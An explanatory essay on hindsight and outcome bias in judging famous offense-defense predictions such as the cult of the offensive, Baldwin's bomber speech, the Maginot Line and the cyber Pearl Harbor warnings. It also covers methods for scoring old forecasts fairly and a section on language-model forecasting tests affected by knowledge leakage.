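# Hindsight bias in calling past offense-defense predictions failures

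## Which predictions are usually listed as failures, and what did they claim?

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was. It can easily enter military history, because those who write it know who won. The bias may well affect the reputation of a few judgments about war that writers still cite as cautionary tales: the faith in the offensive before 1914, the British politician Stanley Baldwin's claim that "the bomber will always get through", France's Maginot Line, and the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that American officials have warned of for decades.

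These four are a kind of standard list, though a writer may cite only two or three at a time. In each case, critics say that somebody misjudged whether attack or defense would have the advantage. An undated essay from the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, uses 1914 and Baldwin to argue that nobody should expect drones, satellites and cyber warfare to decide the next war. Technology Liberation Front's *Sean Lawson tempers cyber doom* (2011) summarizes a discussion in which Lawson, who studies the language of cybersecurity, discussed mistaken predictions about Second World War bombing alongside present-day scenarios of cyber catastrophe.

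### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of international relations use the term "offense-defense balance" for how easy or cheap attack is compared with defense, given the technology, geography and forces of a period. Suppose two neighboring states have equal military budgets. If fifty cents' worth of trenches, mines and guns can stop a dollar's worth of invading troops, defense has the advantage, and both states can feel fairly safe. If it takes two dollars of defenses to stop one dollar of tanks, offense has the advantage, and both will want tanks. A related question is whether it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked, given the forces the two states already have. The answers to the two questions often agree but can differ.

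The offense-defense balance depends on more than weapons. Oceans, rivers and mountains slow an attacker down. Tsarist Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which made an invasion of or by Russia harder to supply. The term is now also used outside warfare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the balance as "the relative advantage between attackers and defenders" and applies it to software that finds security flaws, which can help both a system's owner and an intruder. The political scientist Jack Levy had already complained in the 1980s that scholars used the term in too many senses.

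The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the main reason the offense-defense balance matters in a 1978 article that Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, called pathbreaking. Jervis started from the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself can leave its neighbors less safe. How much less safe depends on the balance. When defense has the advantage, a country can fortify its border without threatening anyone, and nobody has much reason to hurry in a crisis. When offense has the advantage, conquest looks easier and so more tempting, and the side that mobilizes first may win. Even a government with no wish to expand then has a reason to move early, and diplomats have less time to stop it.

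Governments act on what they believe about the offense-defense balance, so a state that wrongly believes attack has the advantage will behave much like one that is right about it, at least until the fighting starts. A mistake about the balance could therefore help to cause a war or lose one. The two world wars became the usual examples. On this account, Europe's leaders expected attacks to succeed before 1914, but the war became a deadlock. In the 1930s Britain and France expected another deadlock, but instead faced the German armored offensive of 1940.

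### What each case claimed

| Case | Who said or assumed it, and when | What they said or assumed | What critics hold against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pre-1914 offensive | Generals, politicians and publicists in most European powers, in the two decades or so before 1914 | Attackers would have the advantage, and wars would be short | The trench deadlock on the Western Front |
| The bomber | Stanley Baldwin, November 10, 1932 | Nothing could protect the ordinary citizen from bombing, and the next war would wipe out European civilization | Bombing in the Second World War killed far fewer people in London than officials had feared, and European civilization survived |
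| The Maginot Line | French governments and the French army, from about 1930 | Fortifications would secure the border with Germany | The German breakthrough in the Ardennes in May 1940 and the fall of France |
| The cyber Pearl Harbor | American officials and commentators, from 1991; best known from Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, October 11, 2012 | A cyberattack could destroy property, kill people and paralyze the country | No such attack on the United States has followed, and the Russian operations of 2016 took another form |

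**The pre-1914 offensive.** Joseph Joffre, who led the French army into the First World War, wrote of a "cult of the offensive" in his memoirs, and Van Evera borrowed the phrase to argue that this cult was a principal cause of the war. He included in it both armies that glorified attack and adopted offensive plans, and civilians who assumed that attackers had the advantage. He quotes Joffre, who declared in 1912 that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive", and Émile Driant, a member of the French parliament, who said in the same year that the first great battle would decide the whole war. He also quotes the British general R.C.B. Haking, who thought that the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". Others were more careful. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi granted that defense was the stronger form of fighting, and claimed superiority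 for the offensive only in the conduct of a war as a whole.

**The bomber.** Baldwin explained his famous sentence in a House of Commons speech on disarmament, published in *A Fear for the Future* (Baldwin, 1932). He argued that defending fighters would have to search sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles, perhaps full of cloud and fog, and that no country could put up enough of them to have much chance of catching the bombers. He added that bombers could hit any town within reach of an aerodrome in the first five minutes of a war, that treaties against bombing would break down under the test of war, and that "the only defence is in offence". His prophecy about European civilization came in the last few lines, addressed to the young men who would have to fight.

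In 1930 the French parliament funded the **Maginot Line**, a chain of concrete forts along the German border. No single famous prediction came with the forts, so critics inferred one from the forts themselves, that France expected to sit behind its defenses and be safe. Some evidence supports this reading. About three months into the Second World War, the French prime minister described the Western Front as a deadlock between equal forces, in which whoever attacked would suffer enormous casualties. The following May, German armored divisions came through the Ardennes, north of the strongest forts, and within six weeks France had asked for an armistice.

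The phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" compares a future cyberattack to Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941. C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019) traces it in the American debate back to 1991 and reports that it has fairly consistently meant catastrophic physical damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. Panetta (2012) gave the best-known version in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, though Garamone (2012), in *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense*, noted that the secretary had already given the warning many times, including before Congress. Panetta said attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. In the worst scenarios, they would do several of these things at once, together with a physical attack. He said the result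 "could be" a cyber Pearl Harbor, but gave no date or probability.

### Forecasts, doctrines, warnings and decisions

Only some of this is forecasting, if a forecast is a statement about what will happen that someone can later check against events. Driant's claim about the first great battle and Baldwin's claim about European civilization both qualify. But the core of the 1914 case is a doctrine, a rule about how an army should fight. An instruction to attack may be wise or foolish, and it usually rests on forecasts about firepower, morale or the length of the war, but it can't itself come true or turn out false. A general who expected terrible losses from attacking might still prefer it if he expected worse ones from waiting.

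Unlike the previous cases, the Maginot Line was a construction program. The forts are evidence that France decided to fund fortifications, but identifying a forecast requires other evidence of what the builders expected them to do.

Baldwin and Panetta both gave warnings, which were meant to prompt action as well as to be right. Baldwin told the House that he wanted to direct people's minds to air disarmament, but he was less clear about what they should do. The Spectator (1932) called the speech a psychological triumph that week, but complained that he had left both ends of his practical argument unresolved, and asked whether he meant to propose abolishing flying. Panetta was more definite. He asked Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 and said that the country would remain vulnerable without legislation. His speech was a plea to prevent the attack it described. As a forecast,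 it committed him only to the view that such an attack was possible, which is a very weak claim. The 25 years of repeated warnings around his speech are perhaps easier to fault. According to the study *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, public debate up to 2016 treated the attack as "always supposedly just around the corner", which at least implies that it would come soon.

The word "failure" can also refer to a false forecast, a bad decision or a bad result. A forecast is false when events do not match it. A decision is bad when it was a poor choice given what the decision-makers knew or could have found out. A result is bad when they had good reason not to want it. People easily confuse the three, and the most common mistake is probably to infer a bad decision from a bad result. The fall of France in 1940 was a terrible result, but whether building the forts was a bad decision depends on what else the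 money could have bought and how France would have fared without them.

A false forecast also doesn't prove that a decision based on it was bad. Even if no cyber Pearl Harbor ever comes, the bill that Panetta wanted might still have been worth passing to guard against the lesser attacks he also described, such as the Shamoon virus, which had wrecked more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company two months before he spoke.

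In 1930s Britain, politicians used the same forecast to support opposite policies. *It's that quote again — II* (2019), a post on the air-power history blog Airminded, describes a later debate in which the government and the Labour opposition both accepted that the bomber would always get through. Baldwin took this as proof that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while Labour took it as proof that an air arms race was futile. Even if the forecast had turned out to be entirely true, that would not have shown which side was right.

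### Which way the errors point, and what may distort them

Critics accuse the generals of 1914, Baldwin, and Panetta of overrating attack, and the builders of the Maginot Line of overrating defense. So even if every charge is correct, the list can't show that people always exaggerate the power of the offensive. The two charges against France are also connected, because the confidence in defense between the wars came largely from the experience of trench warfare. The later error, if it was one, began as a correction of the earlier one.

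Panetta also fits a little awkwardly among those who overrated attack. People disagree about whether offense has the advantage in cyberspace, and Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, borrowed the 1914 label for what he saw as a growing and mistaken consensus among American military leaders that it does. Panetta hardly addressed that question in his speech. He said that one very damaging attack could happen, which is a much weaker claim than saying that attacking is generally easier than defending.

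Three things may make these predictions look worse than they were. First, some of the original claims were vague, so a later critic can choose the reading that failed. Second, writers retell the cases selectively, keeping a striking line and dropping its reasons and setting. Third, the people judging the predictions know the outcome, which the forecasters did not know at the time.

The treatment of Baldwin's speech suggests that the worry about retelling is serious. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) counts it among the most misunderstood of famous speeches. Airminded observed, on the speech's 75th anniversary, that people usually quote the same couple of lines and ignore the rest, and that some of them wrongly say Baldwin was prime minister at the time. (He was Lord President of the Council, a cabinet post with no major duties.) The Hoover Institution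 essay calls him prime minister and joins the bomber sentence, from early in the speech, to the line about the end of European civilization, from the last paragraph, with only an ellipsis between them. The ellipsis omits the calculation about cubic miles and the whole discussion of disarmament, so what is left sounds like a single wild prophecy.

The effect of knowing the outcome is harder to notice, because it influences which facts seem relevant. Cancian (2016), in *Slaughter on the Somme*, gives an example from the First World War. Before the war, Europe's generals could look back on both the siege of Petersburg in the American Civil War, with its 35 miles of continuous fortifications, and the Austro-Prussian War of 1866, which mobile armies had finished in seven weeks. They did not yet know which of the two to learn from. Historians who know about the trenches of the Western Front can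 pick out Petersburg as the lesson the generals missed.

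## How does knowing the outcome change judgments about the past?

Psychologists can test Cancian's suspicion about Petersburg, that historians pick out the right precedent because they know how the war went. One way is to give different readers different endings to a war that hardly anyone has heard of, and see whether they judge its start differently. Baruch Fischhoff did this with students in Israel in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), which began the experimental study of hindsight bias.

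### Four endings to one war

Fischhoff used a passage of about 150 words from a history book on the war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gives reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their raids. The older British commanders knew only the plains, where enemies ran away from a resolute attack. British troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses".

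Fischhoff assigned the students at random to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence reporting the outcome, which was different for each group. The British had won, so three of the groups read a false outcome. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, given the passage.

| Outcome | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read this ending |
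|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

He repeated the experiment with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy, and he tested the war and the near-riot twice, with different students. In all 24 comparisons, the students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than the students who had read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The difference for the British victory, 23.4 points, was the largest, so it isn't typical. Only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending treated it as inevitable by giving it a probability of 100%.

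Fischhoff also expressed the effect as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. On average, the students behaved as if news of an outcome had multiplied its odds by 1.96. A 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Doubling that gives 0.86, which is a probability of 0.86/1.86, or about 46%. Fischhoff wrote that the news roughly doubled an outcome's perceived likelihood, but it was the odds that roughly doubled. Doubling the likelihood would have given 60%. The ratio varied from 1.2 to 3.5 and tended to be higher for endings that had looked unlikely beforehand. If that holds for real history, hindsight changes judgments most for the results that surprised people most, which would include many famous campaigns, since campaigns often become famous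 because they surprised people.

The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. The students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Those who had read of a British victory gave 5.78 to the fact that officers learned caution, compared with 4.28 from students who had read no ending and 4.11 from those who had read of a Gurkha victory. This makes sense, because a British victory makes the early defeats look like lessons. Other changes are harder to explain. Students who thought the Gurkhas had won gave less weight to the Gurkhas' bravery and favorable terrain than students who had read no ending. With about 16 students in each group, some of this is surely noise, but the ratings depended on the reported ending in every run of the experiment. Petersburg may have come to seem important in the same way.

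### Learning from an outcome

Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Fischhoff imagined a judge who has already seen four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. Another Gurkha victory makes the record three out of five, so the judge may reasonably raise the estimate from 50% to about 60%. If the Gurkhas had won 50 of 100 such wars, one more victory should barely change the estimate. How much to learn from one outcome depends on how much one knew before, and students who knew nothing about mountain warfare could reasonably learn a lot. Because each group believed the ending it was given, the first experiment alone can't show that anybody reasoned badly, even though the four endings contradicted each other.

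People err when they attribute knowledge gained from the outcome to someone who had to decide without it. A military writer in 1919 could rightly conclude from the First World War that frontal attacks on trenches were hopeless without far more artillery. Saying that any competent officer should have reached that conclusion in 1913 is a further claim, and perhaps a wrong one.

Fischhoff's other two experiments tested for this error. In the second, he asked 80 students to read the passages with endings and answer as they would have without knowing what happened. If they could set the ending aside, their estimates should have matched those of the students who never saw one. Their estimates were higher in 13 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 points, close to the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In the third, students guessed how other students who didn't know the ending had answered.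 Of the three experiments, this is the closest to what a historian does when assessing a general. Students who knew an ending credited the others with more foresight in 14 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 8.7 points.

The Gurkha war, which writers on hindsight often cite, did not fit the overall pattern in Fischhoff's second experiment. Students who tried to ignore the British victory put its probability at 29.8%, compared with 29.4% among those who had never read of it. Across the war's four possible endings, knowing the outcome raised estimates by only about one percentage point on average, and for two of the endings the estimates fell. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error, and he may well have been right, since the estimate for a British victory rose by 13 points in the third experiment. Still, the study's only military case was the one in which people came closest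 to ignoring the outcome, as he had asked.

Fischhoff had better evidence from a study with Ruth Beyth, in which participants did not have to imagine that they didn't know the outcome. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their answers, which the researchers compared with the written originals. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

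### How well the finding has held up

Two teams have since repeated the second experiment, with opposite results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found the bias, with an effect size of 0.60. (This effect size is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) The same team also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40.

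In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) preregistered their plan before collecting data. They tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of 0.12, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37. One would expect the interval to be centered on 0.12, but it isn't, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Either way, the effect is much smaller than Chen's. A public atlas of replications lists these two studies under Fischhoff's paper, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, along with another failed replication from 2024. The two failed replications report their main result in almost the same words and may come from one project.

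The disagreement concerns the experiment in which people had to ignore what they knew. It matters because the case for calling the effect an error depends heavily, though not entirely, on that experiment. In *Hindsight Bias*, Blank, Musch and Pohl counted more than 150 articles and chapters on hindsight in the three decades after Fischhoff's paper, and two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff wrote that later work had found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, and that other disciplines had linked it to problems in medical diagnosis, patent decisions, court judgments and historical analysis.

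Hindsight bias is probably real and common, but its size seems to vary a great deal with the people, the question and the method. So it would be a mistake to correct every verdict on the Maginot Line by assuming that hindsight doubled the odds. The experiments are a reason to check each verdict against what people wrote at the time.

### When the probability is known and the verdict still changes

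Hindsight bias changes how probable an event seems. Knowing the result can also change people's opinion of a decision, even when they know exactly how probable that result was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey called this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made.

In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The participants were American undergraduates. Some read that the operation succeeded, and others read that the man died. Both groups knew about the 8% risk and understood that they had all the relevant information the physician had. Even so, participants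 rated the thinking behind such decisions as better when the result was good. When Baron and Hershey asked them, participants mostly agreed that the result shouldn't count.

A bad result can be fair evidence against a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose that careful planners fail 20% of the time and careless ones 60%. Failure is then three times as likely with a careless planner, so someone who started at even odds should now think it 75% likely that the planner was careless. Baron and Hershey ruled out this justification by giving participants all the information the physician had. Historians have part of what the decision-makers knew, often from plans and the minutes of meetings. The more of these records they have read, the less the result should affect their judgment.

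The two biases can also reinforce each other. Someone who thinks in hindsight that a defeat was predictable will judge the loser's plan more harshly because the loser failed to foresee the defeat, and more harshly still because the plan lost.

### Do specialists resist it?

The students in Fischhoff's experiments spent 20 to 30 minutes on events they had never heard of. A historian who has spent years in the archives might be less biased by knowing the outcome, because they have read what people expected at the time, or more biased, because they have spent those years building an explanation of why things turned out as they did.

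In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts in diplomatic history, military history and international security about scenarios in which famous events nearly turned out differently. One concerned the Marne, where the French and British halted the German advance in September 1914. Many of the experts resisted such scenarios, especially those who liked tidy explanations and believed in general laws of world politics, such as the idea that states will always combine against one that threatens to dominate them. Someone who holds that view would think Germany was bound to lose eventually, and that better luck at the Marne could only have delayed its defeat.

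This resistance isn't always hindsight bias, since a general law may be true, and a historian may have good evidence that one battle could not have changed the result of a war. But the experts tended to reject the scenarios that would undermine their own theories, which suggests that they weren't judging each one purely on the evidence. Knowing a subject well doesn't seem to stop people from seeing its outcomes as more orderly than they were.

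Tetlock and Lebow then tried to reduce this sense of inevitability. In an experiment on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, experts estimated how likely peaceful and more violent endings had been at successive points in the crisis. Some of them first broke the violent endings into more specific possibilities and thought about each in detail. This led them to give the violent endings higher probabilities and to see the actual outcome as less certain.

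But it also made the estimates incoherent. When outcomes cover every possibility and don't overlap, their probabilities must add up to 100%, but the experts' estimates added up to more. In an invented example, an expert might give peace 80% and war 20%, then divide war into four kinds and give each 10%. That raises war to 40% while peace stays at 80%, for a total of 120%. Experts who were more open to alternatives were especially prone to this, because they found every scenario somewhat plausible.

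Dividing each estimate by the total, which in this example puts peace at 67% and war at 33%, makes the numbers add up to 100% but doesn't make them accurate. If the expert had divided war into eight kinds, the corrected figure for war would probably have been higher. Imagining alternatives therefore helps people notice that an outcome was not inevitable, but it is a poor way to estimate how likely that outcome was.

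### What reduces the bias

In his review of fifty years of research, Fischhoff concluded that warning people about hindsight bias has "no discernible effect", though he thought that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help. One reason warnings fail may be that people don't notice their judgments changing. In 1975 he proposed that people fit a new fact into everything else they know about an event almost at once, so that the whole story makes sense. He also suggested that people who know the ending work backward from it. Someone who solves a maze from the exit may never see the wrong turns that a person starting at the entrance could take.

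If that is right, a critic of an old prediction should start by reading what people wrote before the event, in the order they wrote it, and noting which facts they argued about and what else they thought might happen. Imagining other outcomes is useful at this stage, as long as nobody takes the resulting percentages too seriously. Where people wrote down their forecasts, the critic should use those and ignore what they later remembered saying. The Nixon study suggests that memoirs are a bad source for past forecasts, even when the writers are honest.

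A critic who uses any of these methods still knows how the war ended. The surest way to remove the effect of that knowledge is to ask people who don't have it, as Fischhoff did with his first group. He could do this because he had picked an obscure war, but everyone qualified to judge the French plans of 1914 knows how they turned out.

### Judges that have not read the ending

The same problem has recently come up in tests of how well language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can forecast events. Waiting for events to happen can take months or years, so testers often ask about past ones. But the internet text used to train a model usually includes what happened. A common solution has been to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date, which is very close to Fischhoff's second experiment.

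In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models released in 2024 and 2025 could ignore outcomes they had already learned. They used 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, some settled before the models' training data ended and the rest afterward. They graded the answers by Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The models did much better on the older questions, as one would expect if they had read the answers. When the researchers told them to ignore everything after January 1, 2023, 52% of that advantage remained.

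Human forecasters found the two sets of questions about equally hard, which suggests that the older set was not simply easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran past those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data stopped before them, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have read about, GPT-5.1 did only slightly better.

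In an automated check, 98.8% of the explanations written by models trained specifically to reason contained no reference to later events, yet these models kept a larger advantage on the old questions than the other models did. One model, asked whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, wrote that such ceasefires are rare and suggested 10–20% as a rough starting point, then answered 4%. A careful forecaster with no knowledge of the result could have given the same answer for the same reason, so the explanation alone doesn't show whether the model relied on that knowledge. Similarly, a historian explaining why an attack was bound to fail may cite only facts available at the time, yet be confident because they know the result.

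The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, which is discouraging for judging old predictions about war. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, the method is likely to work especially poorly when an ordinary chatbot is asked to judge Baldwin's speech "as if it were 1932".

Limiting the sources a model can look up is not enough either. According to *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), searches restricted to pages from before a given date still return pages that were updated later, which substantially inflates the measured accuracy of forecasts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a less obvious leak, in which a date-restricted search returned an article about how the US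 Electoral College works that was relevant only because of the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Every fact in such an article may be old, but its place in the search results still hints at what happened later.

Some researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts alone. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM from English texts published between 1700 and 1913. To check that no later information had got in, they measured the probability it assigned to short descriptions of historical events. The probabilities began to fall for events from around 1913, whereas a modern model's were no lower for recent events than for old ones. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model trained on texts from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a Polish equivalent, also lists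 Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. These dates suit the standard list rather well. One could in principle ask a model from 1913 whether a European war would be short, or ask talkie, whose cutoff falls less than two years before Baldwin gave his answer, whether bombers could be stopped.

Some information from after the cutoff date still gets into the models. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie contained facts about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues found information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in TypewriterLM. They traced it to periodicals that began before 1913, whose later volumes were included because the library's catalog dated every volume by the year the series began. Such leaks seem to be rare. Even with generous scoring, they found knowledge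 of no more than 0.9% of post-cutoff events in any model they tested.

A bigger problem is that these models do poorly on questions about events before their own cutoffs. On the strict scoring, the best version of TypewriterLM correctly dated and explained only 6.2% of the pre-1913 events that the researchers asked about, and talkie did so for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text came from books in Harvard's library, mostly American ones. It might show roughly what an English-speaking reader of 1913 would have found surprising, but it is a poor substitute for a French staff officer who had studied recent wars and read the army's own reports.

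## How can an old prediction be judged fairly?

A critic judging the plans of a French staff officer from 1913 can't consult him and already knows how the war went. Working out what a prediction meant before checking whether it came true can help the critic judge it fairly.

### One sentence with several meanings

Levy complained in 1984 that writers used "offensive/defensive balance" in several senses, and the balance can favor offense in one sense and defense in another. Some writers meant how much territory an attacker could take. Others meant how much an attack cost compared with defending against it, or how strong the incentive was to strike first. Others classified weapons by their features, so a mobile weapon, for example, might count as offensive and a fixed one as defensive.

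Suppose a general writes of a long-range gun that a tractor can tow: "This weapon will favor the attacker in the next war." War comes, and both sides have the gun. The attackers advance only ten miles in a year. Before the gun, attackers needed three dollars' worth of forces to overcome one dollar's worth of defenses, and now they need two dollars' worth. On the first day of the war, the side that fires first destroys half of the other side's guns.

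| What "favor the attacker" could mean | What happened | Was the general right? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will take a lot of territory | They advanced ten miles in a year | No |
| Attacking will become cheaper than it was | The cost fell from three dollars to two | Yes |
| Attacking will be cheaper than defending | It still took two dollars to overcome one | No |
| It will pay to strike first | The side that fired first destroyed half of the enemy's guns | Yes |
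| The gun has the features of an offensive weapon | It was mobile and had a long range | Yes, whatever happened in the war |

Judging the general's claim by the cost of attack alone gives two answers, because "favor" can mean that the gun helped attackers or that attackers ended up with the advantage. If he meant only that the gun had offensive features, people could have checked his claim without a war. Those features are also a poor guide to who will benefit, since a defender can tow guns to wherever the enemy is breaking through.

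A critic can often work out what the general meant from the rest of what he wrote, or from what he asked the government to buy. If he wanted shelters to protect the guns from a surprise bombardment, he was probably thinking about the advantage of striking first. If two meanings remain possible, a fair critic judges the prediction under each.

### From a sentence to a score

Many predictions about war combine several claims in one sentence. Suppose the general adds that, if war breaks out within ten years, the guns will break any fortified line within a month and the war will end within a year. He could be right about fortified lines and wrong about the length of the war, so a critic should judge the two claims separately.

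Judging a detailed forecast as a single claim is too harsh. In an experiment described in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* (Fischhoff, 1980), people generally preferred betting that seven independent events, each with a 90% chance, would all happen to betting on a coin toss, although the chance of all seven happening was only about 48%. A forecaster who made seven such predictions in a paragraph would probably get at least one wrong, even after estimating every probability correctly. Fischhoff also cited research in which adding detail to a description made the event seem more probable, so detailed scenarios may persuade people at first and look foolish later.

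After splitting the claim, the critic needs to establish five things about each part:

- **Subject.** Whose guns did the general mean, and against whose forts? The failure of a poorly trained army with the same guns might not count against him.
- **Measure.** Breaking a line could mean making a hole in it or getting an army through.
- **Deadline.** The general gave the guns a month. Without a deadline, he would have made an open-ended prediction, which the passing of time can weaken but never refute.
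- **Condition.** He was talking about what would happen if war broke out within ten years. If it didn't, his forecast is untested, which is different from false.
- **Probability.** Did he think this was certain, likely or just possible?

The probability a forecaster had in mind is usually the hardest part of an old prediction to recover. According to *Confronting Another Axis* (2024), CIA analysts led by the historians William Langer and Sherman Kent judged that an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility". Later that week Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, asked Kent what they had meant by "serious possibility". Nitze couldn't tell from the wording, so a critic reading the estimate decades later is unlikely to be able to either.

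*Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2024) cites a study in which the median reader of intelligence reports took "likely" to mean 75% and "very unlikely" to mean 10%. Writers use these words differently, so it is safer to give each phrase a range of probabilities.

Once a critic has a probability, they can grade it with the Brier score. A forecast of 70% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.7 squared, or 0.49. A forecast of 100% for the same event scores 1, the worst possible score. The last column of the table shows the average score over many events that each really have a 70% chance of happening.

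| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, since that should occur about three times in ten. Suppose ten wars each have a 70% chance of ending within a year, and seven do. Someone who said 70% every time would get the best average score in the table. But someone who said 50% would score better on each of the three long wars, so a critic who looked at only one of those would prefer the worse forecaster.

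One failure is still some evidence against a forecaster. Suppose the true chance of a short war was either 70%, as the general thought, or only 20%. A long war has a 30% chance of happening if he was right and an 80% chance if he was wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 against him. Someone who started at even odds should now think it 27% likely that he was right, which is a substantial drop but doesn't settle the question. A forecaster who claimed to be certain, as Haking did when he invoked the sun in the heavens, can't attribute the failure to bad luck.

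The score for the Yugoslavia estimate depends on what "serious possibility" meant. Because the attack never came, the estimate scores an excellent 0.04 if the phrase meant 20%, but 0.49 if it meant 70%. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, consider any definitive measure of accuracy problematic when analysts hedge, write vaguely, or make several statements at different times. If someone changed their mind as new evidence came in, Friedman and Zeckhauser would score each estimate separately and average the results, which at least stops a critic from quoting only the worst one.

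### What the author could have known

A score measures how close a forecast came to the outcome, which depends on the difficulty of the question as well as the forecaster's skill. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare a meteorologist in the Atacama Desert, one of the driest places on earth, with one on Mount Washington in New Hampshire, where the weather is extremely unpredictable. The desert meteorologist will almost always get the better Brier score, even with less skill. Meteorologists can correct for this because they have long records of rainfall in both places. Major wars are too few and too different from one another to provide a comparable record.

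Under the foresight standard, a critic has to judge an old military prediction only on evidence that its author had or could have obtained. In 1970, the historian David Hackett Fischer used the term "historian's fallacy" for the opposite mistake of assuming that people in the past had the same perspective and information as those who later analyze their decisions.

One of Fischer's examples was Pearl Harbor. Critics had argued that the United States should have foreseen the Japanese attack because there were so many signs of it. Fischer, drawing on the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, answered that there had also been countless signs of other possibilities.

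Douglas Southall Freeman, who wrote a long biography of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, tried to avoid hindsight bias by not learning about later events while he worked on a given period. Fischhoff admired the idea but observed that most people already know Lee surrendered at Appomattox. Freeman could hardly forget that, but he could avoid criticizing Lee for ignoring a message that hadn't yet reached him. Critics of an old prediction can likewise avoid faulting the forecaster for ignoring evidence that wasn't yet available.

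Because the foresight standard includes information a forecaster "could have obtained," it doesn't excuse avoidable ignorance. A general who never read his own observers' reports from a recent war is still accountable for knowing what they said, but he isn't accountable for knowing what was locked in a foreign government's safe. Most cases fall in between, and Ikani and colleagues list circumstances that should make a critic more or less forgiving. These include how sharply events broke with the past, how fast they moved, whether an enemy was using a new kind of deception, and whether the analysts had enough staff and expertise.

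Ikani and colleagues also use Robert Jervis's distinction between mistakes made despite sound analysis and mistakes that better collection or analysis of information would have prevented. Only the second kind reflects badly on the analyst. Correct predictions need the same check, because analysts can be right by luck. For example, an analyst who overestimates an enemy's army and underestimates its air force by a similar amount may get the overall threat about right.

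A fair judgment also depends on what problem the person was trying to solve. Fischhoff discussed the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank led to a $125 million judgment against Ford, reduced to $6 million on appeal. If Ford had saved, say, $50 on each of a million cars, the $50 million total might have left it ahead in strictly financial terms. Fischhoff thought the company might have made a clever tactical choice but misunderstood the larger problem, since it overlooked the damage to its reputation and perhaps put its own health above society's.

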